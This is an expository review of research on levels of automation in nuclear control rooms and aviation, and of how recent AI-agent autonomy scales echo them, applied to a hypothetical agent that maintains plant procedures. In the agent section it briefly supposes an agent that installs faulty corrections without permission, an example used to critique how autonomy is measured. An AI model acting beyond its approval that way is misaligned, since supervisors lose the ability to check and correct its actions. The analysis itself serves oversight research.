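Jamieson and Skraaning suggested, pessimistically, that the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in reality. The study's results do not quite support that conclusion. Counts and durations measure how busy the devices are, while levels mostly describe who decides and who acts. A protection system that trips the reactor once in a fraction of a second has more authority than a controller that has adjusted a valve for an hour. The failure of these indexes therefore doesn't prove that the experts' judgments were arbitrary.

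Whole scenarios are poorly suited to ranking by level of automation. The versions compared in the procedure experiments are much easier to rank, because the task stayed the same while the software took over more of it. Applying a finding about those versions to an entire control room, where dozens of devices start and stop during one event, requires a ranking that nobody has produced.

### Smaller nuclear studies

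Two smaller studies with nuclear tasks give mixed support to the prediction. In one, by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), participants used a simulated remote-controlled robot to handle nuclear material. This was one of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and its results fit all four parts of the prediction. Tau was 0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 for performance after a failure, −0.78 for workload and −0.63 for situation awareness. But moving material with a robot is a single task under direct control, and supervising a reactor with a crew is quite different.

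The other study is closer to control-room work. Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, used Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that beginners can learn quickly. They randomly assigned 27 people, most of them interns with no nuclear experience, to one of three types of procedure. Type I displayed only the text. Type II added plant data and checked the logic of each step, and Type III also put the controls inside the procedure. Each person started up the reactor three times and dealt with a loss of feedwater three times.

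| Measure | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from electricity during start-up | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Workload rating, out of 10 | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

Workload fell with each increase in automation, as predicted. In Watkins and colleagues' comparison of consent with veto, by contrast, the more automated rule made participants feel more hurried. Routine performance improved from Type I to Type II, but not clearly from Type II to Type III. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type II may be a "sweet spot", since it also led to the fewest reactor trips. The revenue figures alone don't establish that performance peaks at Type II, because the difference between Types II and III was not significant.

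The ratings of situation awareness are also hard to compare with those from Halden. Hall and colleagues calculated theirs by taking how well participants thought they understood the situation, subtracting the demand on their attention, and adding the attention they had available. A procedure that reduces demand therefore raises the score even if participants understand no more. During start-up, Type II scored significantly higher than Type III, but across both scenarios the differences were not significant.

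The analysis seems to count each run as a separate observation, so ten people with Type I provide 30 start-ups. One person's three runs tend to resemble each other, so this approach probably exaggerates statistical significance. The loss of feedwater was a plant fault and the software never failed, so the study does not test the more worrying half of the prediction, about what happens when the automation fails.

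### How much a few expert studies can refute

To support their case, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four studies in the meta-analysis whose participants weren't students and added their own Halden experiment. The table shows the tau values they listed in 2018. A dash means the study provided no value.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
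|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel doing an unfamiliar task | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Reactor operators at Halden | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

The average for routine performance is 0.04 in the expert studies, compared with 0.66 in the 12 student experiments that measured it. This difference supports Jamieson and Skraaning's warning against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. The 2014 team had reported that expertise made no difference to the pattern, but they had so few expert studies that they had little chance of detecting a difference.

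The table is much less informative about failures. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a value, a zero, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. Its 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14). Even if the Halden result belongs in this column, as the published paper implies, two null results are weak grounds for rejecting a prediction.

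Small studies often miss real effects. If each study has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, three independent studies will all miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). A non-significant result counts strongly against an effect only if the study would probably have detected a real one. Researchers could argue against an effect more directly with a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and an effect of a stated size. The answer would depend partly on the size they chose, but that choice would be explicit.

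The two sides also disagree about how general the prediction is. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as universal, so a well-run experiment without the effect is a serious problem for it. Their critics treat it as a tendency that depends on the display, the training and the other tasks competing for attention. Several contrary experiments wouldn't necessarily refute a tendency, but a tendency is less useful to a designer, because if a good display can remove the effect, the degree of automation alone doesn't predict how a crew will perform.

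Critics often point to aircraft accidents in which experienced pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. These accidents are convincing evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not that it becomes more common as the degree of automation rises, because accident reports leave out the flights on which the same automation worked well or the pilots recovered. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often pilots faced similar failures at each degree of automation.

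The expert studies therefore don't refute the prediction, but they do make it unsafe to rely on. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for reactor crews, and a designer who uses it to justify a control room needs that evidence. In a 2024 work on nuclear regulation, Xing and Hughes Green shared the concern that simple laboratory experiments generally don't predict performance in complex process control.

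### Whether to refine the levels or drop them

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber agreed with them in their 2018 exchange that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results and that research should move closer to the problems real designers face. Kaber wanted more detailed models that would describe automation precisely enough to make better predictions, but Jamieson and Skraaning thought it was time to consider abandoning the levels.

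They doubted that researchers would ever have enough data for more detailed models. In 1985 Harold Price, one of the developers of the NRC's early method for allocating functions, had written that the necessary data on human performance did not exist and probably never would. Their doubt was reasonable, because the Halden experiment tested only four conditions. Covering all 81 profiles of the four-stage model for a single task would take 21 experiments of that size, with licensed crews who are scarce and expensive. With a good model, researchers would not have to test every profile, but they would still have to check the model against many of them.

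Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that greater detail would help, because they suspected that the underlying concepts were wrong. They argued that behaviour in complex plants emerges from interactions that no one can deduce from a description of the parts. This may be true, but the student experiments show that the concept has some predictive value, since people given more automation for a simple task usually do better while it works. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that designers might use the levels to make predictions for simple settings. Their disagreement with Kaber is about how far those predictions extend.

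Separating the experiments at the boundary between analysing a situation and choosing an action made the pattern look much stronger. But the 2014 team examined this boundary after seeing the results, and a more detailed model will almost always fit old data better. A proper test of the model requires predicting the results of new experiments, with crews and with software that fails.

Kaber also argued that the levels are "handy" and that designers should not throw them away until they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a poor predictor, and that attachment to the levels had discouraged people from looking for a better one.

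Which side is right depends on how a team uses the prediction. Using it as a reminder to test what happens when the software fails takes little effort and may prevent a serious mistake. It could do real harm if the team skips that test and relies on the prediction instead, because the team might assume that a modest degree of automation will keep its operators alert. A team that drops the prediction can still use the labels to describe a design.

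Jamieson and Skraaning favour building prototypes and testing them in realistic settings, then drawing general lessons from the results. This suits a reactor project that already needs simulator trials, but each trial evaluates one design, and the general lessons may take years to accumulate.

Since 2020, part of the debate has moved from degrees of automation to kinds of failure. In the meta-analysis, performance after a failure meant how well operators took over by hand when the automation broke down completely. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments had relied too heavily on such sudden, unexplained losses. Real failures may be harder to recognise. A faulty sensor can make a correctly written program do the wrong thing, or a controller can mask a leak by compensating for it. Designs with the same degree of automation might prepare a crew well for one of these failures and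 badly for another. The Halden researchers have begun testing how operators respond to such failures, starting with whether the failures cause difficulties in realistic simulator runs at all.

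## Objections to ranking automation on a single line

Even if levels of automation don't predict how a crew performs, they could still be useful for ranking designs, provided the ranking makes sense. Critics in aviation, computing and defence doubt that designs can be sensibly ranked on any single line from manual to automatic. Some of their objections are much easier to answer than others.

### Many devices in different states

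Suppose the water level in a steam generator is falling and the crew distrusts one of the level gauges. An operator has switched the feedwater valve's controller, which relies on that gauge, to manual. The standby pump's program is ready to start the pump, and the protection system is ready to trip the reactor. On the NRC's scale, the valve is at level 1, the pump at level 4 and the protection system at level 5. A minute later, the operator selects a different gauge and returns the valve controller to automatic.

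No single level of automation describes this plant, because its devices operate at different levels, and those levels can change from minute to minute. Averaging isn't a sound way to combine them, because the levels are only ranked and the gaps between them may not be equal.

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's report to the FAA, describes several airlines whose policies first defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using the levels in training and in flight, several concluded that no such hierarchy exists, because pilots select features separately and in different combinations. These features include the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which displays steering guidance) and the flight management system (which calculates the route). Those airlines then changed their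 policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

The more features a system has, the larger the share of combinations that cannot be ranked against each other. If pilots could switch each of the four features on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations, which form 120 pairs. One combination is clearly more automated than another if it has all the same features switched on and at least one more. This rule orders 65 of the pairs. In the other 55, each combination has a feature on that the other has off, such as the autopilot in one and the automatic throttle in the other. With ten features, 89 per cent of the pairs have no clear order.

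A rigid hierarchy can also lead to bad advice. Some airlines told pilots to turn off all the automation if they were confused about it. The working group thought this might be too simplistic, since it may sometimes be better to disengage the autopilot and leave the automatic throttle on. Similarly, a reactor crew that distrusts one gauge has good reason to take over the valve that depends on it, but not to disable the standby pump's program.

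The working group based this finding on interviews and other references. It didn't say how many airlines had changed their policies or measure whether their pilots flew better afterwards. But the airlines had tried the levels in daily work, so their experience is more persuasive than a theoretical objection. ACT ARC, a later FAA advisory committee on airline training, noted a related problem, that policies had focused on the automated systems or their levels when the automation was only a tool for managing the aircraft's path. A reactor crew could make the same mistake by concentrating on which devices should be in automatic instead of on the water level.

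The oil industry offers weaker evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling at which a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. A technical group had already spent five or six meetings reviewing the two well-known ten-level scales. One audience's silence doesn't prove much, but these people had a practical reason to want a scale that worked.

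Defenders of levels can reply that this objection applies only when a whole plant or aircraft is given one level. Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered a single decisive step, and a level can describe who starts a particular pump under stated conditions. This answers the objection as far as description is concerned, but engineers can then no longer simply say that one plant is more automated than another. They are left with a long list of levels, some of which change during operation.

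### Automation and human control on separate axes

A single line from "manual" to "automatic" implies that people lose control whenever automation increases. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is often false. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated but let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. If automation and human control can increase together, they are separate quantities and need separate scales.

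Shneiderman plots automation from left to right and human control from bottom to top. Playing the piano belongs at the upper left, because people want to master it themselves. Airbags and pacemakers belong at the lower right, because nobody has time to intervene. Simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps are at the lower left. The upper right, where both are high, is the goal for complex, poorly understood tasks.

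Designers can also go too far in either direction. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its designers believed it could not fail, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which interlocks can prevent. On a jet, for example, an interlock blocks reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

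The table gives illustrative ratings of three control-room systems on the two axes. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes the middle one, a support system that Idaho National Laboratory has been developing. It monitors the plant, helps diagnose faults and recommends responses, but takes no action itself.

| System | NRC level | Automation | Human control | Position |
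|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater valve that an operator adjusts by hand | 1 | Low | High | Upper left |
| Support system that diagnoses and recommends | 2 | High | High | Upper right |
| Protection system that trips the reactor | 5 | High | Low | Lower right |

The support system's operator still makes every decision and takes every action, and may make better decisions because a computer has already compared hundreds of readings. The two axes show this, but the NRC's single scale places the system between the other two, which might suggest that its operator has given up some control.

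The objection is less convincing if "control" means authority over each decision. An operator who must approve a pump start has more authority than one who can only veto it, and much of the ten-level scale is about this kind of difference. Shneiderman, though, often seems to mean control over the result. A controller that holds the water level steady takes thousands of small decisions away from the operator but keeps the level closer to the value the operator chose. The two-axis diagram therefore refutes the inference that an operator with less authority over individual actions has less influence over the plant, but it doesn't refute a ranking by authority.

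Shneiderman also reads too much into the older models when he says that both the ten levels and the four-stage model imply that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues advised against high levels of decision automation for many risky decisions.

Two engineers may also disagree about where a system belongs, because neither axis has a unit. A computer-based procedure that stops for approval at every hold point seems to belong at the upper right. But if its operators approve everything without looking, they have little actual control, even though the design is the same.

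### What the operator and the machine need from each other

A level of automation specifies who does a task. But the person or machine doing it may need information, warnings or help from the other, and two designs at the same level can differ in how well they meet these needs. A designer who specifies only the level therefore leaves out something that affects whether the task succeeds.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich developed a method called interdependence analysis to fill this gap. An analyst divides a task into steps and lists what each step requires, such as a reading, a piece of knowledge or an action. For each way of dividing the work, the analyst gives two ratings:

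- **The performer** can meet the requirement reliably, can meet it but not with complete reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it.
- **The supporter** could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, must help for the step to succeed, or cannot help.

The ratings show where one party needs the other's help and where that help is only useful. The analyst then works out what the design must provide so that each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

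The table applies the method to one procedure step: start the standby feedwater pump once its oil pressure is high enough. The program is the performer, and the operator is the supporter. The ratings are again illustrative.

| Requirement | Program | Operator | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the oil pressure | Can do it, but a faulty sensor would mislead it | Could make it more reliable by checking another gauge | A display of which sensor the program is using |
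| Know that maintenance work on the pump has finished | Cannot do it | Must help | A way to mark the pump as unavailable |
| Send the start command | Can do it reliably | Could make it more reliable by starting the pump if the program fails | A manual control that works without the program |
| Confirm that water is flowing | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable by watching the steam generator's water level | The expected flow and the time the pump should take to reach it |

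The maintenance requirement has the largest effect on the design. Under operation by consent, the operator can refuse to start a pump if workers are still at it. Under the NRC's operation by exception, the program may start the pump before anyone can mention the workers, so someone has to keep a reliable, up-to-date record of which pumps are unavailable.

The analyst can then reverse the roles, so that the operator starts the pump and the program supports the operator by blocking the start if the oil pressure is low. The operator can first ask the maintenance team whether it has finished. This arrangement protects the workers better but depends on the operator having time to act. The analysis clarifies the choice but doesn't determine which risk matters more.

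Jamieson and Skraaning add that research on levels gave them no useful guidance on questions about the crew. When they worked on concepts for highly automated plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one program that represents them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. An interdependence table could include a column for each operator, whereas the usual scales refer only to "the human".

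Doing this for a whole procedure takes considerable work. With 60 steps, four requirements per step and two ways of dividing the work, the analyst has to make 960 ratings, because each combination needs one rating for the performer and one for the supporter. Assigning a level is far quicker and can give the analyst a starting point. For example, if the level is operation by consent, the analyst can start with what the operator needs to know before approving, which the NRC's guidelines already require reviewers to ask.

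Researchers also have little evidence that interdependence analysis, the more detailed method, improves performance. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on making automation easier to understand. None tested the model of observability, predictability and directability that underlies Johnson and colleagues' approach. The search ended in January 2021 and covered only experiments that compared degrees of transparency, so other tests may exist. Still, it would be unfair to reject levels for weak evidence without also asking for evidence that interdependence analysis works.

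The critics also disagree with one another. Shneiderman rejects Johnson's view of computers as partners and prefers to treat them as tools that people operate. This disagreement matters little for the pump, because under either view the program can't find out by itself that the maintenance team has finished.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Experiments on displays suggest that operators perform differently with different designs at the same level of automation, so the level alone does not seem to determine performance. During the small coolant leak, the pressurizer controller adds water and keeps the water level normal, which hides the leak. A display showing that the controller is adding more and more water could reveal the leak without changing what the controller does.

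Human factors researchers call this kind of design "automation transparency". Skraaning and colleagues point out that the word can mislead, because in some other fields a "transparent" system is one that users don't notice. They describe MCAS as deliberately transparent in this second sense. They suggest calling visible automation "apparent" instead, and credit Sheridan and Verplank with introducing the term "apparency" in 1978.

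*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. Two covered the automation of individual components, including interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and programs. The more transparent designs showed automatic activity beside the components on the plant displays. They also had separate displays for following controllers and programs, and gave spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing.

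In the third study, automation carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up. With the less transparent design, operators had to infer what it was doing from the plant's measurements. The more transparent design added two displays showing details such as the current part of the sequence and past and upcoming actions. The table summarises the results that van de Merwe and colleagues extracted from the studies.

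| Measure | Component automation | Procedure automation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster with transparency | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Success in reaching the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in one study, better in the other | No difference |
| Checks of system information | No result given | Fewer |

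Situation awareness improved only in the second component study, when spoken messages explained which equipment had failed and why. Messages that described only the automation's behaviour did not improve it. But the operators rated their own awareness, so the improvement may partly reflect greater confidence.

The worse detection in the third study is a reason for caution about simply adding displays. Operators may have spent less time looking at the plant because they were reading about the automation, or they may have trusted the automation more and checked less. The studies can't separate these explanations. They also can't show whether the kind of automation or the design of the displays caused the difference, because both changed between the component studies and the procedure study.

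The third study is probably the 2009 Halden experiment in which Jamieson and Skraaning looked for operators who had lost touch with the plant. Both involved automation that took a plant through a cold start-up, and the 2009 experiment also varied transparency. According to their slides, it varied staffing for several units, overview displays and scenario complexity too, which would make the lack of benefit harder to interpret. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about assuming that the benefits of automating components extend to automation that carries out procedures.

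Research outside nuclear plants generally supports transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium improvement in speed and better situation awareness. People also depended more on transparent automation, which helps when the automation is right but could do harm when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from people who were not experts in the task, as in 12 of van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) counts the Halden work among expert studies that generally support transparency, but only the two component studies clearly support it.

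How people and automation hand tasks to each other is another feature that a level doesn't describe. Researchers at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, varied the handover method and the transparency of the display. Trust depended mainly on the handover method (p = 0.002) and did not increase significantly with transparency alone (p = 0.098). Situation awareness was best with voluntary handovers and the less transparent display. Designers therefore can't assume that more transparency is always better, just as they can't assume that a higher level of automation is always worse.

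Few people who defend levels believe that the level alone determines performance, which is the idea these experiments refute. Defenders can still say that a higher level has a certain effect when everything else stays the same, just as a drug can lower blood pressure even though diet also affects it. The Halden studies of transparency did not compare levels, so they can't show that the level has no effect. Showing that would require comparisons between levels, like those in reactor simulators that failed to support the predictions.

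The objection still matters in practice because a design team has limited time and money. If better displays improve fault detection more than a lower level of automation does, the team should work on the displays first. An experiment with licensed crews could test the approval and veto rules, each with plain and with informative displays, to measure the size of each effect and whether good displays reduce the difference between the two rules.

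### The Defense Science Board's advice to abandon the levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using "levels of autonomy". The report came from a task force on unmanned vehicles set up by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. After reviewing many military studies on the subject, the task force concluded that the levels did little to help designers.

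The task force reasoned that a system can be at more than one level at once, because a person may handle some functions while a computer handles others, and the division can change during a mission. It also thought that levels focused attention on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator. Developers had treated the levels as milestones and added functions to reach them, without asking what combination of person and machine would do the job best.

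According to the task force, the military had expected unmanned aircraft to fly 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. It was fairly common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The task force blamed the high cost partly on designs that worked well in expected conditions but adapted badly to new demands.

It proposed examining each design in three ways instead. Applied to a reactor start-up, its framework would raise these questions:

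- **Who uses the automation?** An operator moving control rods needs different help from a supervisor coordinating the whole start-up.
- **When do they use it?** The best division of work may differ between heating the plant, reaching criticality and raising power.
- **What does the design sacrifice?** A program that performs a normal start-up very efficiently may cope badly with a faulty gauge.

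For the last question, the task force listed five trade-offs, including efficiency against thoroughness and short-term against long-term goals. These questions are more useful to a designer than a request to reach level 4. But the task force offered the framework only as a starting point, and its report does not show that teams using it produce better designs. The lessons from military vehicles may not fully apply to reactors, where tasks are more stable and procedures are more detailed.

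The report still relied partly on a single line, since it described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to extensive delegation with only high-level supervision. It therefore objected mainly to fixed steps and to their use as a development plan. The distinction matters for nuclear regulation because the NRC doesn't treat a higher level as progress.

The report also prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), in which Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues examine common misconceptions about autonomy. Johnson's participation links the board's criticism to interdependence analysis.

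### What a modest scale can still do

The Defense Science Board wrote that Sheridan had intended levels of automation as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given time, and that later users had misread them. If so, the misuse is a reason to stop using levels as development targets, but not necessarily to stop using them to describe that interaction.

A shared vocabulary is valuable, but only if its users agree on the definitions. The working group on aircraft automation found that airlines had no common terms for the functions of their systems, and that even "automation" could mean different things within one organisation. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of slides on the lessons from airline operations, calls levels useful for communicating ideas but hard to put into practice. The same is true in nuclear control, where an engineer can explain "operation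 by consent" in a sentence, but "operation by exception" causes confusion because people use it for different rules.

Designers can also use a list of levels to find options they might otherwise miss. A team choosing between a manual start-up and a fully automatic one may not think of a program that stops for approval between phases. This option isn't necessarily the best one, and the list may leave out others, but considering it takes little effort, and the team can reject it after a simulator trial.

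Defenders can also point out that a descriptive scale doesn't have to predict anything. Librarians categorize books without claiming that the category determines how good a book is. A fair test would have ten engineers independently label the same 30 plant functions. If they usually agreed, and a reviewer could tell from the labels who had to approve each action, the scale would have served its purpose.

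A scale can be made more consistent by narrowing what it covers. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 version of the SAE driving levels excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both can affect a car's motion. They doubted whether such a simplified scheme could support design and regulation. A nuclear scale could similarly exclude interlocks, which can stop an operator from opening a valve. The scale would be easier to apply, but engineers would need another way to describe interlocks.

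### Which objections the existing models already meet

Some of the criticism applies to the ten-level scale but not to its successors. The table shows how far the four-stage model and the NRC's six dimensions (level, function, process, modes, flexibility and reliability) address each objection.

| Objection | Four-stage model | Six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One level can't describe many devices in different states | Partly: it separates kinds of work, but each task needs its own profile | Partly: modes and flexibility cover changes, but each system needs its own description |
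| More automation need not mean less human control | Largely: a machine can do all the analysis while an operator makes the decision | Partly: an engineer can give a separate level for each function |
| A level leaves out what people and machines need from each other | No | No |
| Other features also affect performance | Partly: the design procedure considers reliability and the consequences of errors | Partly: reliability, process and modes are included, but displays are not |

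The four-stage model deals best with the supposed trade-off between automation and control. The Idaho support system, for example, can have a high level of automation for analysis, a low level for decisions, and none for carrying out actions. Each stage still has a single scale from manual to automatic, but the scale covers a narrower kind of work, so the ranking is easier to defend.

The six dimensions give a fuller account of how a system changes during operation. They could record that a feedwater controller has two modes, that the operator can switch between them, and that the controller is less reliable when one gauge fails. But they don't cover what the crew can see, which O'Hara and Fleger deal with in the NRC's general guidelines on displays. Two pump programs could therefore be described identically on all six dimensions even if one showed why it was about to start the pump and the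 other showed nothing.

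## How autonomy levels for AI systems repeat the older scales

AI agents raise the old problem of how much a machine may do before a person has to agree. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a database. Researchers have proposed many autonomy scales for agents, and some of the proposals cite the older scales they draw on. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of a company's own agents, introduces its levels with a history that starts with Sheridan and Verplank.

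To compare the scales, suppose an agent maintains the written procedures at a nuclear plant. It finds that the procedure for starting the standby feedwater pump gives an out-of-date minimum oil pressure, drafts a correction and sends it to a supervisor. If the supervisor approves, the agent installs the new version on the control-room screens; if the supervisor doesn't answer, the agent waits.

This agent is easy to place on the older scales. It is at level 5 of the ten-level list and at operation by consent on the NRC's five-level scale. A four-stage profile also shows that it does the analysis and the installing but only recommends a decision.

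### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names each level after the user's role.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions and waits for approval | Plan and direct all the work |
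| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's tasks |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Give feedback, request changes or pause the work |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply what is missing, such as a password, and approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision and finds its own way around obstacles | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

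To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3 the agent may ask what its report should contain, while at level 4 it chooses a format and only asks the user to confirm it.

The procedure agent is at level 4 because it works alone until the correction needs a signature. A level 1 agent also waits for approval of any action it suggests, but at level 1 the user runs the whole job. Level 4 is therefore closer to the NRC's operation by exception, in which the automation runs on its own and operators approve critical decisions, than to operation by consent. An engineer who sees the word "approver" might wrongly assume that every action at level 4 needs approval.

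In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 4 agent offers other report formats if the user rejects the first. They don't give a general rule for a user who never replies, and none of the five levels is a veto rule. At level 5 the only control is an emergency switch, so a supervisor who objected to one correction would have to shut down all the agent's work.

They also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The first round resembles the test of what a machine does when the operator is silent. The procedure agent would stop at the approval step and fail that round, which correctly shows that it isn't at level 5.

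However, the test makes an agent's level depend on its capability, which the scale was supposed to exclude. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks alone, 85 per cent with approvals and 95 per cent with advice. The same agent is at level 5 if the pass mark is 65 per cent, level 4 if it is 80 and level 3 if it is 90. An agent that installed faulty corrections without asking would also fail the first round. It could then get a lower level than a more reliable agent, unless the evaluators looked for actions it had taken without permission.

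Feng and colleagues want an outside body, such as a government institute, to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level. The certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. For instance, a developer who gave the procedure agent access to a second database would have to apply again.

### Permission and ability

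The best-known earlier scale comes from "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The paper rates systems on performance and generality, and has a separate scale for autonomy. This runs from no AI (level 0) through AI as a tool (1), a consultant (2) and a collaborator (3) to fully autonomous operation.

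According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible but doesn't determine which one people should choose. Capability therefore limits how autonomous a system can be, and the designer chooses a level within that limit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI autonomy scales, links the two more closely, describing levels of autonomy as correlated with levels of generality.

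The role names are easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues call the AI a consultant at level 2, while Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant at level 3. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the Morris scale and level 2 on the Feng scale.

The procedure agent fits the earlier scale poorly. A level 2 system takes a substantial part in the work, but only when a person calls on it. If the supervisor asks for the correction, the agent may be at level 2. If it finds the error by itself, it is no longer at level 2, but it doesn't reach level 3 either, because that requires an equal partner in setting goals. The rating depends on who started the work, which doesn't affect whether the agent may install anything.

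Scales published in 2026 differ over whether autonomy means permission or ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ranks permission:

- **A0:** the agent only observes.
- **A1:** it analyses and proposes, but can't itself cause a consequential effect.
- **A2:** it takes consequential actions only after approval.
- **A3:** it takes them alone, within set limits.
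- **A4:** it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents.

The procedure agent is at A2, and this scale makes clear that silence does not count as approval, so the agent takes no consequential action until someone approves it. The step from A3 to A4 is less natural because delegating is different from acting without approval. No level describes an agent that can delegate subtasks but still needs approval for every consequential action.

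*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one rating for what it may do and another for what it can do. Separate ratings would have helped with the reactor trip, which has great authority but very simple logic. However, the permission scale combines how independently the agent acts, how hard its actions are to reverse and how hard its failures are to contain, which needn't increase together. An agent that installs corrections without asking may keep every old version, so an operator can restore one in seconds, while an agent that asks first may overwrite the only copy.

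By contrast, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help. The researchers divide records of agents' work into steps of different sizes, rate the complexity of each step and derive autonomy levels from the results. By this measure, the procedure agent would become more autonomous if it learned to make harder corrections, but not if it simply no longer needed the supervisor's approval. The measure can support testable predictions about whether an agent will manage a new task, but not about whether a supervisor will catch its mistakes.

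*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. A fixed office program needs an autonomy score of at least 0.95 for level 0, while an agent based on a language model needs only 0.5 for level 1. The required score can be lower for the agent because its work is less predictable than the scripted work of the office program. The agent must also meet other conditions, such as using at least three tools with a success rate of 60 per cent when circumstances change slightly. Numerical conditions make the levels easier to check, but someone still has to choose the thresholds and decide which abilities count.

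Other scales combine the division of work with another factor. *Data Agents* (2026) describes six levels for agents that manage and analyse data, with the SAE driving levels as a precedent. As the level rises, both the work and the responsibility for it shift from people to the agent. But a supervisor can remain responsible for a correction that an agent wrote by itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), higher levels mean less input from users and less code from developers. These two can also vary separately. The reactor trip, for example, needs no input from the crew when it acts, but engineers specified everything it does.

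The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy much more narrowly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the standard as defining an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. The procedure agent would not be autonomous in this sense even if it installed every correction without approval.

### The NRC's levels for AI

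The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261) contains another scale of autonomy levels, which it calls "notional". The plan prepares the agency to review AI that the nuclear industry may want to use.

| Level | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0. AI not used | None |
| 1. Insight | Assists people's decisions, in uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
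| 2. Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person checks and carries out |
| 3. Operation | Makes decisions and carries out operations that could affect safety, security or control, under human oversight |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Does so, and adapts, without relying on human intervention or oversight |

The procedure agent falls between level 2, where a person carries out the recommendation, and level 3, where the AI makes the decision. The agent installs the correction, but the supervisor makes the decision. The scale therefore has no clear place for operation by consent, which is a separate level in the NRC's guidelines for control rooms.

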